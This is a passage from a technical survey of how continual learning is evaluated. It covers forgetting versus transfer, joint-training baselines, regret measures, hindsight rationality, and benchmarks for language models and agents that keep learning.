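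This problem is clearest on the CLEAR streams, where the classes never change. On CLEAR100, accuracy on past years rose by an average of 5 points with plain training and 9 points with FOMAML, both starting from random weights, so the correlation there compares amounts of improvement. Extra photographs of the same 100 classes would help with both past and future years.

Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment on Split CIFAR-10 that held the data constant. They compared plain training with two weight penalties that store no examples. The figures are for an 18-layer network.

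| Method | Average forgetting (points) | New-task accuracy, k = 10 (%) | New-task accuracy, k = 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 32.1 | 71.6 | 79.1 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 26.4 | 72.7 | 80.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 22.0 | 74.3 | 82.0 |

Here too, less forgetting was associated with better transfer, so extra data can't be the whole explanation. But elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting by ten points and raised accuracy on new tasks by only about three points, with overlapping confidence intervals.

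Zhang and colleagues found an even weaker link. They trained a network on 18 tasks of ten classes each from a set of small photographs, then retrained it on classes it had never seen, using between 50 and 1,600 examples. Replay with 2,000 stored images raised accuracy on old tasks from 39.9% to 60.1%, but on new tasks only from 58.6% to 59.7%. Another method used switches to turn off features a task didn't need, so that training on the task left them unchanged. It reached 61.0% on new tasks but only 45.5% on old ones. Adding GDumb with 2,000 stored images raised accuracy on old tasks to 59.8%, but on new tasks only to 61.2%.

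They also describe two imaginary learners that show why neither score implies the other. One trains a separate network for every task, so it forgets nothing, but what it learned earlier doesn't help with a new task. The other stores the last five tasks and trains on them together. It does badly on everything older, but its features come from five tasks instead of one, which could help it learn a new task.

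### The advantage shrinks with more training data

The probes used at most 100 labelled images per class, while the learners trained on each task's full data. Chen and colleagues also report accuracy just after this full training, and the benefit of remembering mostly disappears in those results. The table gives percentages for networks that started from random weights.

| Method | CIFAR-100, all tasks at end | CIFAR-100, each task when new | ImageNet, all tasks at end | ImageNet, each task when new | CLEAR100, all tasks at end | CLEAR100, each task when new |
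|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 57.5 | 81.3 | 13.4 | 72.2 | 52.4 | 47.3 |
| Replay | 72.9 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 69.7 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Training on all old data | 73.9 | 82.2 | 54.7 | 73.6 | 59.6 | 50.9 |
| FOMAML | 79.8 | 82.4 | 59.7 | 71.9 | 61.0 | 52.1 |

On Split ImageNet, re-testing on all past tasks would put FOMAML 46 points ahead of plain training, although the two learned each new task equally well. With nearly 1,000 training images per class, a network could learn a new task without much help from earlier ones. On CLEAR100, the methods that used all the old data kept a lead of about four or five points on new tasks. Its classes stayed the same from year to year, and each year had only about 80 training images per class.

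Retention is a better guide to future learning when labelled examples are scarce. Even then, a researcher may not need it as a proxy for transfer, because the probe measures transfer directly. The probe uses a few labelled examples from the next task, which the learner is about to receive anyway, while the re-test requires test data from every old task.

### Putting old skills to use

A stronger test of whether memory helps is to give learners a new way to use their old skills and see whether the learners that kept those skills gain more. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) ran this test on the robot-arm tasks in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. The arm normally begins each task with 10,000 steps of random movement to collect data. In the new version, it first tries the policy it learned for each earlier task, then collects the data with the one that earns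 the most reward.

The table shows forward transfer on the full sequence of 20 tasks. Behavioural cloning stores examples of situations the arm faced in each old task and trains the network to keep choosing the same actions in them.

| Method | Forgetting | Transfer, random start | Transfer, best old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 0.02 | −0.56 | −0.02 |
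| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.03 | −0.14 | 0.28 |
| PackNet | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Plain training gained almost nothing, presumably because its old policies no longer worked. Three of the four methods that kept their policies gained a lot. Combining behavioural cloning with the best old policy gave low forgetting and the highest transfer, so the trade-off found in 2021 isn't inevitable.

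Part of the gain comes from the repeated tasks, since in the second half of the sequence the arm already has a policy for each task it faces. On the first ten tasks alone, the change still raised transfer from 0.03 to 0.25 for elastic weight consolidation, but only from 0.41 to 0.44 for behavioural cloning. PackNet also benefited little from its old policies, even though it kept them perfectly.

These experiments also show that a re-test can miss knowledge that helps with new tasks. The arm's learning method uses two networks, an *actor* that chooses the movements and a *critic* that predicts how much reward they will bring. A re-test runs only the actor. Wołczyk and colleagues trained the arm on every ordered pair of the ten tasks, including each task followed by itself, and varied what it carried over from the first to the second. Keeping the old critic's weights helped most, with an average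 transfer of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for keeping the actor's weights and 0.09 for using the old policy to collect data.

The old critic was a useful starting point as long as new training could freely overwrite it. Adding a small penalty to keep the critic close to its old predictions lowered the final success rate of behavioural cloning on ten tasks from 0.82 to 0.77.

### When the same material keeps returning

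In most of these image experiments, each class appears in only one task. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) introduces SCoLe, a way to generate streams of hundreds or thousands of partly overlapping tasks, so that old material recurs. The experiments use six image datasets, from handwritten digits to Tiny-ImageNet. Training on one task could still make a network forget earlier ones, but networks trained with ordinary gradient descent steadily accumulated knowledge over the whole stream.

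A re-test after a handful of tasks would miss this slow improvement. But because the material in these streams recurs, the result shows only that forgetful networks can get better at familiar things. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that they also get better at learning unfamiliar ones. In their experiments, plain training kept improving accuracy on unseen classes as the number of tasks grew, though more slowly than joint training did. The robot arm showed no such benefit on its second pass, but it saw each task only twice and began each time with an empty store of data and a new output layer.

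How much memory helps also depends on what the tasks have in common. Chen and colleagues found larger benefits when tasks were more alike. They expect retention to do harm when old tasks conflict with new ones, but they think such conflicts are rare. In Kumar and colleagues' stream of shuffled pixels and labels, an ordinary network has little to carry over from one task to the next. Li and colleagues found in their web-page experiments that replaying old text can help a language model with later text on one subject and hurt it on another.

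## What should a learner that never finishes learning be compared with?

A continual learner's score means little without a comparison. An online accuracy of 58% is excellent if no learner could do better than 60% on the stream, and poor if another learner with the same resources gets 90%. Researchers who re-test on old tasks usually compare with joint training. This comparison suits a test of retention, but it works less well when the correct answers keep changing and learning should never stop.

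### Joint training as a ceiling

Joint training is a ceiling because it uses strictly more information than any continual learner, as *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2023) points out. A method by Momeni and colleagues, described in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025), now matches joint training on class-incremental text and image classification.

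Joint training isn't a strict ceiling, though. Having access to all the data can't hurt in principle, because you could feed it to a continual learner in the original order and get the same result. But the usual baseline shuffles the data, and that can do worse. Wu, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Is Multi-Task Learning an Upper Bound for Continual Learning?*, note that researchers had confirmed the ceiling on various benchmarks without justifying it rigorously, and that a few tasks may interfere with the rest when a network trains on all of them together. In their experiments, each task trained a network to ignore one kind of change to an image, and learning the tasks in sequence often beat learning them jointly. In *T2I-ConBench* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, joint training usually beat the continual methods but fell short on some kinds of image and often overlooked subjects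 with few examples.

A learner can also fall short of the ceiling without forgetting anything. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones on clean images, then small digits from large ones on noisy images. They probed its features on telling odd from even on noisy images, a combination neither task covered. To rule out forgetting, they stored a copy of the network after each task and gave the probe the features of both copies. The probe did better than it did with plain training, but worse than with joint training. They attribute the remaining gap to learning from the two kinds of data separately, which makes it harder to find features that serve both. A similar gap appeared when they split one dataset at random into four parts, so that the kind of data didn't change from part to part.

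Joint training can be a poor standard when correct answers change. Suppose people ask an assistant once a day who holds a certain office. The answer is Ana for 100 days and Ben for the next 100. A model trained on all 200 days at once, without dates, gets the same question with two different answers, so it can be right on only half the days. A learner that repeats the last correct answer it received is wrong only on days 1 and 101, so it scores 99%.

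### Regret against a fixed fact

Learning theory has a more general comparison called *regret*, which is the shortfall in reward against a chosen comparison policy. Usually that policy knows a fixed fact about the world that the learner has to discover. Over $T$ steps, the average regret is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t^{\text{informed}} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t^{\text{learner}}\right]$$

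where the two rewards are those of the informed policy and the learner at step $t$.

For example, a learner chooses one of two coins to toss at each step and scores 1 for heads. One coin lands heads 70% of the time and the other 40%. The informed policy always tosses the better coin. If the learner tosses the worse coin 100 times before it identifies the better one, it gets about 30 fewer heads than the informed policy. Its average regret is therefore about 0.03 per step over 1,000 steps and 0.0003 over 100,000. The average shrinks towards zero because the learner stops falling behind once it has identified the better coin.

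Kumar and colleagues bound an ideal learner's average regret in prediction problems where the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Over $T$ predictions, the average regret is at most $H/T$, where $H$ is the entropy of the fact, roughly the amount of information needed to specify it. Suppose the fact is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. The ideal learner averages the predictions that follow from each possibility, giving more weight to those that have been accurate so far. It therefore gives the whole sequence of answers at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the informed policy gives it, so its total shortfall can't exceed $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits, however long the sequence is.

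### A learner with one bit of memory

The argument assumes that the learner has room to store what it learns. Kumar and colleagues use a stream of bits to show what happens when it doesn't. Each new bit differs from the last with a fixed probability $p$, and the learner earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that $p$ is 0.1 with probability 0.4 and 0.9 with probability 0.6.

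A policy given $p$ predicts a repeat in the first case and a flip in the second, so it is right 90% of the time. A learner that can count flips soon identifies which case it is in and then does equally well.

Now limit the learner to one bit of memory, which it uses to store the latest bit. It has no room to record how often flips have happened, so it must rely on the overall chance of a flip:

$$0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.58$$

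The learner therefore always predicts a flip and is right 58% of the time on average. This is 32 points below the informed policy, and the gap is the same after a million steps as after ten. The learner matches the informed policy when $p$ is 0.9, but when $p$ is 0.1 it is right only 10% of the time and never corrects itself.

Kumar and colleagues call storing the latest bit the optimal solution, but with these numbers a randomised rule does better. Under this rule, the learner stores its next prediction rather than the latest bit. It predicts a flip after a correct prediction and chooses at random after a wrong one. In the long run it is right 83% of the time when $p$ is 0.9 and 36% when $p$ is 0.1, or 64% on average. The gap narrows to 26 points but never closes.

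Some persistent regret is therefore caused by a small memory, so it doesn't show that a learner learns badly. A fairer standard would be the best learner with the same amount of memory. But that learner is easy to misidentify even in a problem this small, and nobody knows what the best learner with a neural network's memory would score on a realistic stream.

### The big world hypothesis

The one-bit learner is an extreme case of what Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton call the *big world hypothesis*, which Javed presented in a 2023 talk and set out with Sutton in 2024. According to a summary of the talk by Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which couldn't represent the best policy even with infinite data. Such an agent does better by adapting continually to its current surroundings than by looking for one final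 solution, even if the rules of the world never change.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. The definition starts from a set of fixed policies, called a *basis*, such as all possible settings of a network's weights. A learning rule chooses a member of the basis after each new experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like the same member.

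Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world that has ten versions, each with different walls and rewards. At every step there is a 0.1% chance that the version changes, and agents aren't told when it does. One agent kept a constant step size in its learning rule, and another gradually reduced its step size to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning received more reward, a result Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

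Under this definition, whether a learner ever stops learning depends on the basis. If the basis contains only "always predict 0" and "always predict 1", the learner that predicts a flip after every bit switches between them forever. Once "predict the opposite of the last bit" is added to the basis, the same learner counts as settled from the start. Abel and colleagues reply that any such definition needs some reference point, and that in practice the available hardware and the choice of network limit the options.

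Their definition suggests comparing a learner with a copy of itself that has stopped learning. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, build a measure on this comparison. They freeze the learner's weights at $\theta_{t-1}$, let the original continue to learn, and add up the differences in squared prediction error:

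$$\sum_{k}\Big(\delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t-1}) - \delta_{t+k}^2(\theta_{t+k-1})\Big)$$

Here $\delta_{t+k}$ is the error at step $t+k$, first with the frozen weights and then with the current ones. A positive sum means continued learning helped.

They also object to explicit limits on an agent's information, such as those Kumar and colleagues use, because such limits are hard to measure or enforce outside simple examples. Instead they treat the agent as a program running inside its world, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose simple rules can simulate any computer. The world then always has more capacity than the agent.

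In one experiment, an agent observed only its own actions and earned reward for behaviour that it could learn to predict but a frozen copy of itself could not. Deep networks with ordinary nonlinear units could not keep earning this reward, but deep linear networks could, and did better with more layers. This tests whether a learner can go on adapting, but not whether the adaptation is useful for anything else. A large lead over the frozen copy can also mean that the copy was poor.

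### Regret against a moving target

If the best policy changes over time, the comparison policy can change too. Researchers mostly study this with *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward from the arm it chose. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) defines *dynamic regret* as the expected reward from choosing the best arm at every step minus the learner's reward.

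Their method has a guarantee that depends on how often the best arm changes. With $K$ arms, $N$ steps and $S$ changes, its average dynamic regret per step is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K(S+1)}{N}}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten arms and nine changes in a million steps, this is 0.01, and it continues to shrink if no more changes occur. If the best arm changes every 1,000 steps, the bound stays near 0.1 however long the run lasts.

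Dynamic regret can also stay high when no learner could do better. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example with two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm 2 always gives a reward of 1 in its good state and nothing in its bad state. At each step, with probability $q$, a fair coin toss decides arm 2's state afresh.

A comparison policy that knows the current state earns 1 on half of the steps and 0.8 on the rest, for an average of 0.9. If $q$ is close to 1, past observations give almost no information about the current state, so the best a learner can do is choose arm 1 and earn about 0.8. Even the best learner therefore has a dynamic regret of about 0.1 per step forever.

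An older alternative, *weak regret*, compares the learner with the best single arm. It fails in the opposite case, when $q$ is close to 0. A good learner then stays on arm 2 while it gives rewards, switches to arm 1 when the rewards stop, and occasionally tries arm 2 again.

| How often arm 2 changes | Best achievable reward | Target for dynamic regret | Target for weak regret |
|---|---|---|---|
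| Almost every step ($q$ near 1) | about 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Very rarely ($q$ near 0) | about 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

When changes are rare, the best learner has a weak regret of about −0.1. A learner that earns 0.85 also has negative regret, so it appears to beat the standard even though it misses half of the available improvement.

The target can even depend on how someone describes the world. When $q$ is exactly 1, arm 2 behaves like a fair coin. If we describe it that way, the best policy always chooses arm 1 and the target is 0.8, but if we describe it as an arm with a hidden state that changes at random, the target is 0.9. The learner's experience is the same either way. *Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (2024) proves a related result, that a learner can know every parameter of such a world and still sometimes choose the wrong arm because it can't see the hidden state.

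### Judging behaviour by hindsight

In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that the usual way of testing agents assumes that learning ends. A researcher trains an agent, extracts a finished policy, and measures its expected reward over many repeated episodes. An agent in the real world can't return to an earlier state to try again, and it would have no reason to keep learning if one fixed policy were best forever. They propose judging the agent's behaviour while it learns, counting all its past experience as training and all its future experience as testing.

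Their standard is *hindsight rationality*. At each point in its life, an agent faces a new "world", which consists of everything that could happen from there on. The question is whether it would have done better in the worlds it actually reached by changing its behaviour in some systematic way, which they call a *deviation*. The regret for not making deviation $\phi$ is

$$\rho(\phi)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(G_t^{\phi}-G_t\big)$$

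where each $G$ is the expected value, given the history $h_t$, of $r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^H r_{t+H}$.

- $h_t$ is everything that has happened to the agent up to step $t$.

- $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight.
- $H$ is how many steps ahead to count.
- $G_t$ is the agent's own return under its learning rule, which chooses a policy from its experience.
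- $G_t^{\phi}$ is the return from the same history if the agent applies the deviation to each policy that the rule chooses.
- The outer sum averages the difference over the $T$ worlds that the agent reached, with equal weight for each.

An agent is hindsight rational for a set of deviations if this regret approaches zero for every deviation in the set, in any environment. The simplest deviations replace whatever policy the agent chose with one fixed policy.

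If only the next prediction counts, a learner that always predicts a flip on the bit stream with $p = 0.1$ earns 0.1 per step, while the fixed policy "repeat the last bit" would earn 0.9. The learner's regret is therefore 0.8 per step, so it isn't hindsight rational. This measure doesn't adjust for the learner having only one bit of memory, but repeating the last bit is a simple policy that the learner could have followed.

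The result depends on which deviations the tester allows. In the two-armed bandit with rare changes, an agent that always chooses arm 1 has no positive regret against any policy that sticks to one arm, but it earns only 0.8 where 0.9 is possible. The tester would detect this shortfall by including policies that react to recent payouts, as long as $H$ is large enough for those policies to benefit.

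### Objections to hindsight rationality

One of three objections that Bowling and Elelimy discuss is that nobody can know what would have happened under a deviation. They reply that a tester can estimate it if the agent behaves randomly enough to sometimes take the actions the deviation would have taken. The tester gives those cases more weight. If the deviation always takes an action that the agent takes 20% of the time, each such case counts five times. The estimate is correct on average, but the weights multiply over successive steps. Ten such steps give a weight of nearly ten million, so for long horizons the estimate could be too noisy to use.

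Another objection is that an agent that had followed the deviation from the start would have reached different situations. Bowling and Elelimy deliberately measure regret in the situations the agent did reach. Suppose a robot drives into a ditch in its first minute and spends a year there. Nearly all the terms in the average start from inside the ditch, where there may be no better policy, so the robot can have almost no regret despite its disastrous first minute.

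The measure therefore doesn't rank agents, which is the most serious objection to using it as a benchmark. A second robot might stay on the road and learn to deliver parcels, but have higher regret because it could have chosen better routes. It would score lower for adaptation without being the worse robot, because the two robots faced different situations. Bowling and Elelimy call this a fair objection. They think an intuitive partial ordering may be possible, but a total ordering doesn't seem to be. In their view, hindsight rationality is best for judging whether an agent adapts effectively, and leaderboards may still need expected discounted reward.

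### What a benchmark can use now

The ranking problem largely disappears when a learner's answers don't affect the data it receives, as with a stream of photographs or web pages. All learners then see the same data, so a fixed policy earns the same reward whichever learner we compare it with, and the learner with the lowest regret against that policy is the one with the highest reward. Regret therefore ranks learners the same way as online accuracy, though it adds a reference point.

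Joint training can supply that reference point, since a network trained on the whole stream approximates the best fixed policy in hindsight. The tester should score this network on held-out items from the same periods, because it could have memorised the stream. On a changing stream, however, a good learner may outperform the jointly trained network, as in the example of Ana and Ben.

The most practical test for agents whose actions affect what happens next is Kumar and colleagues' average reward, measured over many runs in the same simulated world with the same limits on computation. Simulation also lets researchers vary an agent's memory and estimate what is achievable. But *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing synthetic environments change in unnatural ways and poorly represent a small agent in a much larger world. A large network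 may be able to learn everything in such an environment, in which case the test won't show how well it chooses what to retain.

A continual learner can be compared with two simple baselines on almost any stream. One is a frozen copy of the learner, which shows whether continued learning helps at all. The other is periodic retraining, which Kumar and colleagues describe for electricity prices. At the end of each month, a new network is trained from scratch on the last twelve months of data and used for the next month. This wastes the computation used to train earlier networks, and it can't learn anything that takes more than a year of data. If a continual learner beats its frozen copy but loses to monthly retraining with the same amount of computation, retraining is the better choice.

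## How are language models and agents that keep learning tested?

A language model can keep learning in its weights or in text that it stores. *TiC-LM*, for example, trained its models' weights on eleven years of web pages. The alternative is to freeze the weights and let the software around the model, called its *harness*, collect text such as the conversation so far, notes, instructions and records of past attempts. *Agents*, systems in which a language model works through a task by running commands or calling other programs, mostly learn this way.

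An agent can still forget when its model's weights are frozen. The model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so the harness has to select or shorten what it has stored. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) shows that old and new experiences then compete for the space. An agent also changes as it compresses its history and revises stored facts, as Zhu, Ro and colleagues point out in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), yet most tests examine it only when it is newly deployed.

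In 2026, researchers were re-testing these systems on old tasks and also measuring how much experience helped them with new ones.

### A hundred sets of facts in one model

In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 100 sets of questions and answers, one after another. After each set, they re-tested the model on every set it had been trained on so far. They did this with three datasets: 10,000 random pairs of symbols, 10,000 facts about fictional topics, and 5,000 real questions that the model couldn't answer beforehand.

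The model could not keep old examples, and its input did not show which set a question came from. The tests reused the training questions because random pairs of symbols have no pattern to generalise. The scores therefore measure memorisation, and a model that passes might still fail a reworded question.

The researchers combined four ways to reduce forgetting:

- **Generated replay.** Before each new set, a frozen copy of the model writes 300 sequences resembling its old training data, and the model trains on these alongside the new facts.
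- **Self-distillation.** A penalty discourages the model from changing its outputs on the new questions, as in Learning without Forgetting.
- **A weight penalty.** This protects the weights that mattered most for earlier sets.
- **Merged LoRA.** LoRA trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. The merged version adds each finished matrix into the weights and starts a new one for the next set, whereas the usual version keeps adjusting the same one.

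With plain training, the final accuracy over all 100 sets averaged 1.2%. Perfect accuracy on the last set alone would produce an average of 1%, so the model had kept almost nothing from the earlier sets. The best single method averaged 8.1%, and all four methods combined averaged 34.9%.

The researchers also measured a *half-life*, the number of later sets after which accuracy falls below half its starting level.

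| Dataset | Final accuracy, best single method (%) | Final accuracy, best combination (%) | Half-life, plain training | Half-life, best single method | Half-life, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 4.2 | 23.2 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| Fictional facts | 7.5 | 41.8 | 1 | 6 | 32 |
| Real questions | 12.5 | 54.8 | 2 | 11 | 44 |

Half-life can distinguish models that have the same average accuracy. A model with 35% accuracy on facts of every age and a model that remembers only the newest 35 sets have the same average, but they would suit different users. In these experiments, accuracy kept falling as facts aged under every method, so the combinations slowed forgetting but did not stop it.

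Most of the improvement came from generated replay and merged LoRA, which worked much better together. On the real questions, the pair gained 46.9 points over plain training, while their separate gains add up to 13.9. Zhang and colleagues chose the settings on the same three datasets, though with the sets in a different order, so Cha and Cho's objection to tuning on the test stream partly applies here.

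Re-testing suits this experiment because the researchers made sure that each question in the two artificial datasets had only one correct answer across all the sets. No later fact could make an earlier one wrong.

### Re-testing the software around a model

An agent's harness can also lose abilities. A new memory may change what the agent retrieves for an old question, or a revised instruction may break a procedure that used to work. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, use re-testing to control these losses as well as to measure them. Their system keeps the language model frozen and updates the harness in three steps:

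1. The agent works on the current task and receives feedback.
2. A language model proposes changes to the instructions, the memory, the list of skills, or the rules for choosing among them.
3. The system accepts a change only if it improves results on the current task, produces valid output, and breaks no more than $B$ saved cases from old tasks that the existing harness solves.

The agent can't see the saved cases while it works, and the reported scores come from separate test items.

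One experiment used six kinds of chore in sequence from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of housework. The table compares a version that allowed no losses on the saved cases ($B = 0$) with one that allowed any number. Forgetting is how far the score on each earlier kind of chore fell from its best.

| Harness | Final success (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 47.1 | – |
| MemRL, a memory-based rival | 60.7 | 1.8 |
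| Updated, no losses allowed | 61.7 | 2.6 |
| Updated, any losses allowed | 63.0 | 10.9 |

The two updated versions finished 1.2 points apart, which amounts to one or two of the 134 test episodes, but one of them had forgotten four times as much. It made up for this by learning more, including a perfect score on the last kind of chore, which involves two objects. (The paper's text gives the best rival's score as 55.6%, but its own table has MemRL at 60.7%, so the lead over rivals is about two points, not seven.)

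Another experiment varied the number of permitted losses on a sequence of four question-answering tasks, with 80 saved cases from each old task.

| Losses allowed per update | Final accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 63.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 62.0 | 2.0 |
| Any number | 60.1 | 3.5 |

Allowing one loss gave the best final accuracy. Allowing no losses means rejecting any change that breaks one old case, even if the change would fix many others. But most of the two-point advantage came from one set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, so the best setting could easily differ on another stream. Some forgetting remained even under the strictest rule, because the saved cases are only a sample of what the agent could do.

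In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, a technical report from the company RELAI, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly optimised agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. They found that the gains from successive rounds built on each other only when the process used old cases to check that nothing that already worked had been broken.

### Six streams with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures whether experience makes a system better at later items. It has 301 items in six domains, and the items in each domain share a hidden structure that a system can learn as it works but can't know from pretraining. Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that earlier items would help with later ones.

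| Domain | Items | What the system can discover | What changes during the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | Where the main code is and how to run the tests | A second software project replaces the first |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | The full set of 13 channels, including silent ones | More channels become active |
| Predicting patient survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival in every study | Each of five studies records different variables |
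| Answering database questions | 40 | What the tables contain and how they store prices and dates | A migration changes the database |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Opponents change, and two of the three return |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates by product and city | Only one store's data are visible at a time |

In the database domain, the system answers questions about Amazon product reviews without a description of the tables. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns

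$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{queries used}}{15}$$

A system that remembers that the electronics tables store prices in cents, for example, doesn't have to spend a query finding out again.

After question 20, a migration makes some of this knowledge wrong. It splits the review dates for musical instruments into separate year and month columns and deletes 30% of the original values. It also adds a column of updated electronics prices but leaves the old column in place, so an old query runs without an error but returns an outdated price. Asawa and colleagues often saw systems keep early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

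### Measuring the gain from experience

A high reward could come from a strong model that learns nothing during the stream. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system a second time with its memory wiped before every item. The *gain* on item $t$ is the difference:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with experience}} - r_t^{\text{fresh}}$$

If an experienced system answers a database question with 3 queries and earns 0.8, while the same system started fresh needs 9 and earns 0.4, the gain is the difference, 0.4. A hard question lowers both rewards, so question difficulty affects gain less than it affects a plain learning curve.

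To combine domains with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with experience}} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{fresh}}}$$

where each $\bar r$ is an average over the stream and $r_{\max}$ is the highest achievable average reward. On the database questions, Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 with experience and 0.205 when fresh. Its normalised gain was $0.346/0.795$, or about 44% of the possible improvement.

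The fresh system has no experience of the stream, unlike the frozen copy that Lewandowski and colleagues use for comparison, so gain measures the value of everything the learner has accumulated.

A poor starting point makes a large gain easier to achieve, just as it makes a good forgetting score easier. In the survival domain, the system with the largest gain had the lowest reward of all 12, and its fresh version had done even worse. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which compares every system with the same reference, a fresh GPT-5.4.

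### Plain history against memory systems

The simplest system in the comparison gives the model the whole history of the stream each time. In the notepad system, the model writes and updates its own notes. Mem0 automatically extracts facts at each step and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after every item. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and shortens it when necessary.

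The table gives normalised gains from the paper and from *Continual Learning Bench*, a public leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark. Rewards and costs are from the paper.

| System | Gain, paper (%) | Gain, leaderboard (%) | Reward (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 30 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 19.0 | 39 |
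| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 22.4 | 15.1 | 18 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 10.2 | 50 |
| Notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 3.5 | 32 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 63 |
| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 15.6 | 8.0 | 14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 ties with plain history on gain in the paper and leads on the leaderboard. The confidence intervals on these two are wide (±6 and ±9 points). ACE is far behind and costs the most.

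The streams are also short, at 12 to 120 items, so a large context window can hold much of the history. A system in use for months couldn't rely on that. The results cover only models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. In late November, the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 from April.

Experience sometimes made results worse. In poker, five of the 12 systems won less with experience than without it. The worst case was the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which won about 115 big blinds (the game's basic bet) over 120 hands, versus about 317 when it started each hand fresh. In the sales domain, one agent decided from a single round of feedback that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales for the next five years. A round later, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of 16%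 a year.

Asawa and colleagues split the normalised gain into two parts, stability and plasticity, that add up to the total. Stability comes from the first item after each change in the stream, and plasticity comes from all the remaining items. The stability part relies on very little data. The database stream has only one change, so only one question per run counts towards stability. Stability also mostly measures whether old knowledge helps under new conditions, rather than whether the system can still do the old task. The poker stream does test retention, because the opponent from hands 1 to 20 returns at hand 51 and the one from hands 21 to 50 returns at hand 96.

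### Was there anything to learn?

A gain near zero can mean that a system failed to learn, or that the earlier tasks contained nothing useful. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by controlling what the stream of tasks contains. It compares streams in which later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones with naive streams, which don't guarantee anything reusable. The tasks cover coding, online research, and language and reasoning.

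Memory designs hardly differed on the naive streams, but they differed more clearly in plasticity on the controlled streams. A design that looks no better than others on an ordinary collection of tasks may therefore be better at reusing experience when there is something to reuse. But if real work offers fewer chances for reuse than the controlled streams do, the gains measured on those streams will overstate the gains in practice.

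Several other benchmarks from 2026 include such links between tasks. *ContinualSkillBench* has five domains of 100 connected subtasks each. Working through the subtasks in sequence generally helped, but the benefit varied widely across models and domains. In *Continual Learning Exam*, agents do simulated office work in which later assignments depend on information and files from earlier ones. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* tests whether an agent's past machine-learning research helps it choose a starting point and explore better in its next project.

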